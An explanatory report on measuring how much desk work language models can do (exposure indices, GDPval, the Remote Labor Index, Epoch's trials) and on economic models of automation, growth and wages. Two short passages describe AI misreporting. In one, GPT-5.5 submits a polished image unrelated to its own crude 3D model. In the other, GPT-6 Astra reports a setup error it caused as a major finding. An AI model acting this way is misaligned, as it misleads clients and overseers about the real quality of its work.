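How much office work a language model can do depends on the task, the setting and how many mistakes an employer will accept, much as it does for a robot doing laundry. Above all, it depends on whether somebody still has to finish or repair the result. Some researchers estimate which tasks a model could save time on. Others give models real work and ask people in the same trade to judge the results.

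### Halving the time

Most of the estimates use a rule from the 2023 study by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, whose lead author was Tyna Eloundou. A task is exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out how the labels become a score. A task gets 1 if a general chatbot is enough and 0 if the technology would not halve the time. It gets a weight $\delta$ in between if the saving would need further software or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's score is

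$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \pi_i \beta_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its share of working time.

Eloundou and colleagues set $\delta$ at one half, and that choice strongly affects the scores. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 per cent of the week on tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself, 40 per cent on tasks it could speed up only with a link to the firm's accounts, and 30 per cent on tasks it can't speed up. The bookkeeper's score is 0.5 if $\delta$ is one half, 0.3 if it is zero and 0.7 if it is one. No data can settle which score is right, because $\delta$ expresses how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet.

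Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models re-rate all 18,796 combinations of occupation and task in O\*NET, using instructions written for the AI systems of 2026. They then weighted the seven sets of ratings to fit recorded use of Claude as closely as possible. With $\delta$ at one half, fewer workers are exposed under this index than under the 2023 ratings, but more are exposed if only the tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself are included. The older ratings evidently put much more work in the class that needs extra software. Researchers were still using those ratings in 2026 to study employment.

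Fitting the ratings to Claude's use also moved exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work and towards higher pay, which probably partly reflects who uses Claude. The check is also partly circular, because Anthropic's measure of use leaves out any task that the 2023 study rated as unexposed, however often people bring it to Claude.

Physical work scores low on these indices by design. Mouchel and colleagues' instructions assign 0 to tasks that consist mainly of physical work, and the AI system they describe has no sensors or motors. A machinist's low score is therefore not evidence that machines can't do the job. A high score doesn't show that a model can do a job, because the rule gives full credit even if a person spends nearly half the usual time correcting the result.

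Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, replaced the single label with an itemised account. A language model plays a worker who does a task with the help of a chatbot, and lists each step, the time it would normally take and the time the chatbot saves. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6 per cent of US occupations. (The figure has nothing to do with the 46 per cent of US working time that is physical. One counts occupations and the other counts hours.)

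An itemised account is easier to check than a label because anyone who knows the job can look for a wrong step. But a language model generates the worker, the steps and the minutes, and it may leave out the interruptions and missing papers of a real working day. People rarely use Claude for 79.4 per cent of the tasks the simulation rates as exposed. Wan and colleagues think this shows unused potential, but it could also mean that the simulated savings are too large or that people do these tasks with other products.

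### Text that needs no editing

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of language models' work, which estimates of time saved don't show. The researchers started with O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10 per cent of the time. They collected up to two realistic written examples of each task and had five of 41 models complete each example. The final set covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the job in question. The raters scored every response from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view, with 7 meaning that the manager could use it as it was.

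Across all models, 60.0 per cent of responses scored 7 or more. By a stricter standard, 49.7 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's output, and 27.0 per cent were better.

Longer tasks were only a little harder. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the ratings gives the chance of a usable response as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} T)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need. That makes 69 per cent for a task of six minutes, 63 per cent for one of an hour and 57 per cent for one of ten hours. Earlier tests, mostly of programming, had found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. In that case each new model would suddenly master a band of longer tasks, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. In their own data, newer models were better by about the same amount at every length, more like a rising tide.

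On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, a failure rate of 30 per cent in 2025 would fall to about 8 per cent by the middle of 2030. For tasks of various lengths, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by then. They call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power or improvement in algorithms may slow. However, there was no sign of a slowdown in 2026, and the newest models in their data are more than a year old, so the projection may be too low. The projection covers only written tasks, judged by the lowest of the three standards.

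Mertens and colleagues found the lowest success rate in legal work, at 49.8 per cent, and the highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0 per cent. These rates do not show that mechanics are easier to replace than lawyers, because the study left out purely physical tasks. The remaining parts of a mechanic's job are probably things like estimates, service records and explanations for customers.

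If a mechanic spends a tenth of the day on written work and a lawyer eight tenths, a model with those success rates could do about 7 per cent of the mechanic's job and 40 per cent of the lawyer's. The high score for repair work suggests that its paperwork is fairly routine. Some of the tasks are only partly written, so a model could score a 7 for a convincing repair plan that nobody carried out. Such a plan can be of little use, as Karvonen's brass part shows.

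### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on longer and more realistic assignments. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay among those it classes as mainly digital, meaning that at least 60 per cent of their tasks are digital after weighting for importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 assignments, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. An assignment takes an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks.

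For 220 of the assignments, other members of the same profession compared the model's product with the expert's without knowing which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. In the autumn of 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent. Differences of a point or two between models mean little, because two human graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

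OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, gives no GDPval score. The company Artificial Analysis still uses a version of GDPval with 220 tasks, but it compares models only with each other, on a scale like the one for chess players. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a DeepSeek model at 1600 points, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has Claude Opus 5.5 on top with 1866. By the usual chess formula, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82 per cent of comparisons. Such a score can keep rising for years without showing whether an employer would accept the work.

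GDPval is also easier than most jobs in that the prompt contains everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find out what the client wants, which colleague has the figures, or whether last year's report is the right template, as employees often have to do.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, introduced it in October 2025. According to *AI打工大排行*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they bought 240 finished projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects were worth more than 144,000 dollars in total, or about 600 dollars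 each, and half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. A model gets the client's brief and files, and succeeds if human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has the results up to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the later ones.

| Agent or model | Success rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
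|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 (Manus) | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3 | 99 |

Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the models. For the three models it tested in the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop computer with more than thirty professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Using worker and critic agents this way costs money, but the models got much further with them than they would have alone.

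The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise. Some of the jump may come from grading projects as pass or fail, because one bad part can fail a whole project, as with the machining plans and Figure's toys. If a project has ten independent parts, a model only needs to improve from 84 to 92 per cent of parts correct to raise its pass rate from 17.9 to 41.3 per cent of projects. Clients would still notice a sudden change, because they pay for whole projects.

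The number of parts in this sense has little to do with working hours. Success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, though it fell a little with length in the ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly.

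The judges have to be human because automated ones accept too much inadequate work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older AI models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture unrelated to its own crude three-dimensional model. A judge had to open the three-dimensional model in the right program and look at it to discover this, and AI agents were still bad at that kind of work.

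A commission also has a price, so the index can say something about cost. A client who tries a model first saves the freelancer's fee only if the result is good enough. Trying first pays if

$$p f > m + c$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate, $f$ the freelancer's fee, $m$ the cost of the attempt and $c$ the cost of checking it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to 150 dollars a project. With an average fee of 600 dollars and no allowance for checking, it would have needed to succeed a quarter of the time to be worth trying on every project, and it succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time. At 41.3 per cent and the same budget, trying first would save about 98 dollars a project before the cost of checking. This is a rough calculation, since fees vary widely and a sensible client would try the model only on projects that suit it. But it suggests that within a few months in 2026, giving a whole commission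 to a model first went from a waste of money to a reasonable bet.

### The same model on two tests

GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional's finished work in 84.9 per cent of comparisons on GDPval but only 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and gives the model all the relevant facts. The index, by contrast, includes a great deal of design, animation and three-dimensional modelling, where the model has to operate specialised programs and notice visual flaws, such as amateurish prongs on a ring. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of office work that GPT-5.5 could do. GDPval is a much closer match for the work of an accounts department, and the index for that of an animation studio.

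Most offices also have work that neither test covers well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular work at their employer, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards that human employees have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision. As with the machining plans that scored 95 per cent and ruined the part, a partial score is a poor guide to whether anyone can use the result.

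The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models, though a careful researcher would have been suspicious of so many empty results. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

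The institute also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. A test that drops each task as soon as a model masters it will always look hard. It is therefore only mildly surprising that, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports, none of six newer models met the employee standard in November either.

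Other obstacles have little to do with a model's ability. Apart from physical work and other limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles to further savings in the simulations by Wan and colleagues were privacy and proprietary systems. A clerk who isn't allowed to paste a customer's medical history into a chatbot gains little from a model that could summarise it well. Employers can remove such obstacles with contracts and software, and the 2023 ratings gave half credit for work of this kind. Some customers also prefer to deal with a person, which contracts and software won't change.

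### What computer tasks leave out

All of these studies leave out physical work, but they do so at different stages.

| Study | How physical work drops out | Other work that gets little or no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mouchel and colleagues | Tasks that are mainly physical score 0 | Work that needs software nobody has built yet (half credit) |
| Wan and colleagues | A chatbot saves no time on physical steps | Work that needs private data or a firm's own systems |
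| Mertens and colleagues | Purely physical tasks never enter the sample | The unwritten parts of mixed tasks |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Occupations that are mostly not digital are excluded | Work that depends on tacit knowledge, private data, a firm's own software or talking to people |
| Remote Labor Index | Every product is a computer file | Jobs that a client can't hand to a stranger as a single project |

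GDPval covers 44 occupations that together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year, roughly three tenths of American pay. These are fewer than 5 per cent of the occupations in O\*NET, and the public part of the test has only five assignments for each. Up to 40 per cent of the tasks in these occupations may not be digital. A score of 84.9 per cent on GDPval therefore doesn't mean 84.9 per cent of GDP. Even if a model won every comparison, the test wouldn't show whether it could do the rest of an estate agent's or a nurse's work.

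Adding more computer tasks to the tests would still leave out physical tasks, which take up 46 per cent of US working time by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's estimate. Even a perfect score on every desk task in the country would cover only a little over half of the hours people work. Existing tests also sample desk work very unevenly. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7 per cent of the effort in AI testing goes into subjects like mathematics and coding, which account for 3.5 per cent of US jobs.

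Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, and that tests of those models should concentrate on the fields where they matter most rather than sample work evenly. Their GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the progress of the strongest models, but it doesn't show how well they would do the average job. A test of that would also have to include cheap and tedious tasks.

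Scores on computer tasks may still give some information about physical work if the same improvements in a model help with both. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 include RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, about 2.4 times Fable 5.1's 27.6 per cent. The same upgrade multiplied the score on the Remote Labor Index by 2.3. Karvonen's 2025 tests showed that the two abilities had not always improved together, and controlling a simulated robot is very different from working in a real workshop. But the gain is evidence against the idea that progress on computer tasks brings no progress in robotics.

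## What happens to growth and jobs when only part of work is automated

Suppose language models did all of a country's desk work, well and almost for free, while people kept doing the physical work, which takes up about 46 per cent of US working hours. The country would be richer, but the gain would be limited because people would still have to do jobs such as wiring houses and turning patients in bed. The size of the gain would depend on how far cheap desk work could replace physical work and on what the former office workers did next.

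### Bottlenecks and cost disease

A machinist might spend 30 per cent of the day on programs, drawings and paperwork. If a language model does all of that for free, and the machinist spends the saved time setting up machines and cutting metal, the shop makes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as many parts. A better model wouldn't raise this figure, because the automated tasks already take none of the machinist's time. Setting up and cutting have become bottleneck tasks, which still need people and limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Many economists call them weak links.

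The economist Pascual Restrepo gave the idea an exact form, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies to physical work. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task done, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. An economy could presumably grow forever without more hand-painted portraits, but not without more buildings. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and works out when people would keep doing them. If computing power is limited, a high cost of automation can be enough to keep people in this work. If computing power is unlimited, people would keep doing it only if at least one of the bottleneck tasks were impossible to automate at any price.

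In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how work that is hard to automate becomes more expensive relative to other goods. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise have taken better-paid jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If AI makes desk work very cheap, the same process should push a growing share of spending towards plumbing, nursing and building.

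Computing is an example of how partial automation limits growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The gains are limited because people still have to decide what to calculate.

### A worked example

Economists usually describe an economy of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula:

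$$Y = \left[a\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $P$ is the amount of physical work and $C$ is the amount of computer-based work. All three are multiples of today's amounts, so they start at 1. The weight $a$ is the share of physical work, 0.46 in this example. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily people replace one kind of work with the other. If physical work becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to computer-based work, they use $\sigma$ per cent less of it relative to computer-based work. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 the formula becomes

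$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.46}{P} + \dfrac{0.54}{C}}$$

The results are illustrative. If all workers stay in their present kind of work, $P$ remains at 1. Doubling computer-based work multiplies output by 1.37, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.95. If computer-based work becomes free and unlimited, output rises to 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times its original level. The tenfold increase therefore gives about four fifths of the possible gain.

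If all the office workers move to physical work, $P$ also rises to 1/0.46, and the ceiling becomes 1/0.46², about 4.7 times today's output. In general, the ceiling is $a^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ if nobody moves and $a^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ if they all move. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) multiplies the second expression by the number of people to get the limit on AI research when some research tasks still need humans.

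(The example leaves out machines and buildings, and uses physical work's share of hours as its share of value. It also assumes that a former accountant wires a house as well as an electrician does, which is generous.)

The elasticity matters enormously:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest output if workers stay put (today = 1) | Highest output if all move to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
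| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.9 | about 1,100 | about 2,400 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will be able to do could still differ 500-fold on the ceiling on output if one puts the elasticity of substitution between physical and computer-based work at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. These estimates also come from ordinary changes in price. If desk work became almost free, people might reorganise their lives around it, much as better street lighting removed the need for lamplighters, and the elasticity could turn out higher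 than past data suggest.

The ceiling on output also depends on how much work is left for people. If models could do only half of desk work, people would still have 73 per cent of all work. Free automation of the rest would raise output to at most 1.4 times today's level, or 1.9 times if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. If robots also did, at no cost, all the physical work that Legate-Yang and Massenkoff think they can do in some setting, people would be left with about 12 per cent of working hours. The ceiling would then be about 8 times today's output, or 69 times if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Robots could therefore add far more to long-run output than free automation of desk work alone, but only if they became cheap.

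### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a fuller version of this model to explain why AI researchers and economists expect such different futures. They separate intelligence from what they call effectors, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator, which change the physical world. Better intelligence reduces the effort an effector wastes, but once no waste is left, more intelligence achieves nothing. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball batter with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast.

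In one model, a task counts as physical if it needs a body on the spot, so surgery and classroom teaching qualify. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, a figure borrowed from how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. If the physical side stays the same size, output then levels off however much AI there is. The researchers cite information technology as evidence, since computing power kept doubling for decades but IT added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

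That is a fair warning against inferring growth rates from trends in computing power. But intelligence saturation follows from assuming an elasticity below one, and it disappears when Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 1.33. The evidence from information technology also applies less well to present models, because earlier software needed people to operate it at almost every step.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of US productivity growth came from automation. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Firms move a task from a person to a machine when the costs are equal, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving quickly. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the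 productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if machines had improved just as much at the tasks they already did.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The weakest part of the work is its record of when firms automated each task, which came from asking ChatGPT. Even so, the main lesson, that automating new tasks has mattered more than improving automation of old ones, seems sound.

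### The case for rapid growth

People who expect much faster growth mostly accept that bottlenecks limit growth but dispute how long the bottlenecks will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to this question of timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

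A ceiling on output may also be so high that growth could be extraordinary for decades before reaching it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking is the ultimate weak link, and that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent would prevent runaway growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, the formula above puts the ceiling for that economy at 100 times today's output, or 10,000 times if everyone moved into checking.

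The most important argument for rapid growth concerns robots that build robots. In Kording and Marinescu's model the physical side is the limit because it grows slowly, and they note that the price of industrial robots has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI. If machines could make more machines without human labour, that limit would itself expand. Suppose the robots, mines and factories in such a system produced new equipment worth half of their own value each year, while a tenth of the equipment wore out. If all the output went into expansion, the system would grow by

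$$g = A - \delta = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

or 40 per cent a year, where $A$ is yearly output per unit of equipment and $\delta$ is the share that wears out. These numbers are invented, but slides by Anton Korinek on the Bank of England's website describe a machine economy with the same formula. In his account the price of machine-made goods keeps falling, and what people want from other people, such as human touch, becomes the bottleneck in the human economy.

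A robot industry that expands without human labor would need robots that can do every task in the supply of robots, including mining, building, wiring and repairs, but not unrelated work such as hairdressing. Robots already drive mine trucks and weld car bodies, but they do badly at repair work and on building sites, where conditions keep changing. If people still had to do even one of the necessary tasks, human labor would again limit the industry's growth.

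### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, present three scenarios for how AI might affect the US economy by 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In their model, only tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) are open to AI. These occupations employ 62.4 per cent of workers. All other occupations, from electricians and drivers to cooks and care assistants, are affected only indirectly.

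| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumed:* share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| *Assumed:* share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Result:* GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| *Result:* growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| *Result:* pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
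| *Result:* pay in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| *Result:* unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| *Result:* workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Even in the extreme scenario, output rises by a third, far below the ceiling of 2.2 times, because AI does less than a third of all tasks and still costs about 45 per cent as much as a person for each. Total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, but some of it moves from office workers to other workers. The gain in output goes to the owners of capital. The worked example has no such owners because it treats computer-based work as free.

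Pay for non-office work rises in all three scenarios because demand for building, cooking and care grows as the economy gets richer, while few people move into those jobs quickly. In normal times, 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one outside cognitive work. The share is 10 per cent for managers and professionals and 28 per cent for sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that such moves become harder when many people attempt them at once.

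How the gains are divided depends heavily on how easily firms can add equipment and buildings. In the main extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. If equipment and buildings are much harder to add, the average wage falls by 9.2 per cent, and if firms can add any amount at the same cost, it rises by 30.1 per cent.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, reports objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research. In the model, AI barely affects the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks.

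For the trades, the most important thing Korinek and colleagues leave out is rapid progress in robotics, and this is largely why they stop at 2030. A rise of a third in manual pay would make robots more attractive to employers. The robot in the earlier made-up example had to do 83 per cent of a worker's job to break even. If the worker cost 33.6 per cent more, it would need to do only 62 per cent. The scenario's pay gains could therefore shrink as employers switched to robots.

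### What has happened so far

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published early evidence in a study for Anthropic. They measured observed exposure, their term for the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people bring to Claude at work. Tasks that Claude does without much human help count in full, and tasks on which it assists count half. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but use of Claude covered 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers had no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers.

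Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the small rise for exposed workers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a severe white-collar recession, in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, but it could have missed a small effect.

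Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower on average than in 2022, while the rate for unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 per cent a month. Workers over 25 had no such fall. The result was only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. The fall in hiring agrees with a study the paper cites, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment 6 to 16 per cent lower among workers of the same age in exposed jobs, mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

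Official forecasters expected only slightly slower job growth in more exposed occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 percentage points less growth between 2024 and 2034 for each additional ten percentage points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation as exposed as programming would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure.

Low exposure to AI doesn't make manual jobs secure. Korinek and colleagues calculate from US survey data that, between 2010 and 2019, 1.84 per cent of workers in non-cognitive occupations became unemployed each month, compared with 0.84 per cent of cognitive workers. They put normal unemployment at 5.4 per cent for non-cognitive workers and 2.9 per cent for cognitive workers. During the pandemic, unemployment also rose much more among workers with little exposure to AI. A young person who chooses a trade to avoid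 AI is still joining a group that loses jobs more often, although the group is broad and an electrician's risk may differ from a kitchen porter's.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Weak hiring in offices and rising pay in the trades would fit the bottleneck theory, but at least three other forces could produce the same pattern.

Building data centres takes electricians, pipefitters and construction workers, so spending on AI raises demand for manual work whether or not AI has yet made offices more productive. This demand would fade if the building stopped, and Anthropic's scenarios don't include it. The effect should be strongest near the building sites and in a few trades. If AI were instead raising manual pay by making the whole economy richer, cooks and bus drivers far from any data centre should benefit too.

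The effects of interest rates are harder to separate from those of AI because the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates tend to reduce hiring at young software companies, which employ many of the workers most exposed to AI. Comparing exposed with unexposed workers controls for anything that affects both groups equally, but not for a shock that falls mainly on software. High rates also hold back house-building, so they could hide a rise in demand for tradespeople.

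Pay in the trades also rises when workers are scarce, for instance because many electricians retire or fewer people immigrate. But a shortage leaves fewer people in those jobs, while stronger demand raises both pay and employment, so distinguishing the two requires employment figures as well as pay figures.

In the main version of Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it raises the share of people who do physical work. Research they cite by Hampole and colleagues suggests that office workers had not begun crowding into physical jobs. It implies that the share of jobs in food preparation and serving was shrinking, because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly.

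### Could office workers lower pay in the trades?

In the worked example, once desk work is free, each additional electrician adds as much to output as the one before, so physical workers earn 4.7 times today's average whether or not office workers join them. But real electricians also need vans, tools and buildings to work on. If those stay scarce while the number of electricians grows, each additional one adds less, and pay falls.

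Kording and Marinescu's main simulation holds equipment and computing power fixed while AI takes over more and more desk tasks. Wages first rise, because cheap desk work makes everyone more productive, and then fall as people crowd into physical work. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. But Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. With a larger weight on physical work, wages rose throughout. Doubling the physical equipment also raised wages, and when AI capacity doubled every six months, wages climbed and then levelled off.

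In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 per cent, a loss equal to about 13 per cent of all workers. If all the displaced workers found other work, the non-cognitive workforce would grow by more than a third. Most have not done so by 2030, which is why pay outside offices rises so much. In the long run the model has a single wage for everyone, so tradespeople would lose their pay advantage over office workers. They would still usually earn more than without AI, unless capital remained scarce.

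Displaced office workers would probably move into some manual jobs much sooner than others. A dismissed clerk can start packing boxes or driving a taxi within weeks, but needs years of training to become an electrician. Newcomers would therefore compete first for jobs like packing and driving, which are also among the jobs robots already do best. Lower pay for packers would make packing robots harder to justify, while higher pay for electricians would increase the reward for building machines that do part of their work.

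## Does general economic capability require physical work?

Forecasts of growth and pay depend on how much of the economy's work machines can do. AI companies often make claims about this share when they talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not mention physical work. Whether a system must do physical work to qualify depends on what "most" measures, and on which machines and people count as part of the system.

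### Four kinds of definition

The term "artificial general intelligence" began as a protest against the overuse of "AI", which by 2000 covered spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general ability. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military automation. People have since used the term for quite different things.

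Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, divides OpenAI's economic definition into three conditions: the system covers a broad range of work, does it better than people, and runs with a high degree of autonomy. The definition doesn't require consciousness or human-like thinking. The best reason for such a definition is that it concerns something people outside the field need to know. A finance ministry that expects machines to take over most paid work has to plan for the lost income tax, whatever philosophers conclude about the machines' minds. The definition's weakness is that it gives no unit for "most". OpenAI now seems less attached to the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April put less weight on AGI and more on present problems.

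Other definitions cover only thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory behind human intelligence tests, so an AI that is superb at mathematics but can't form lasting memories still loses marks. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. The case for leaving out manual work is that intelligence differs from output, since a surgeon who breaks both wrists can't operate but is as intelligent as before.

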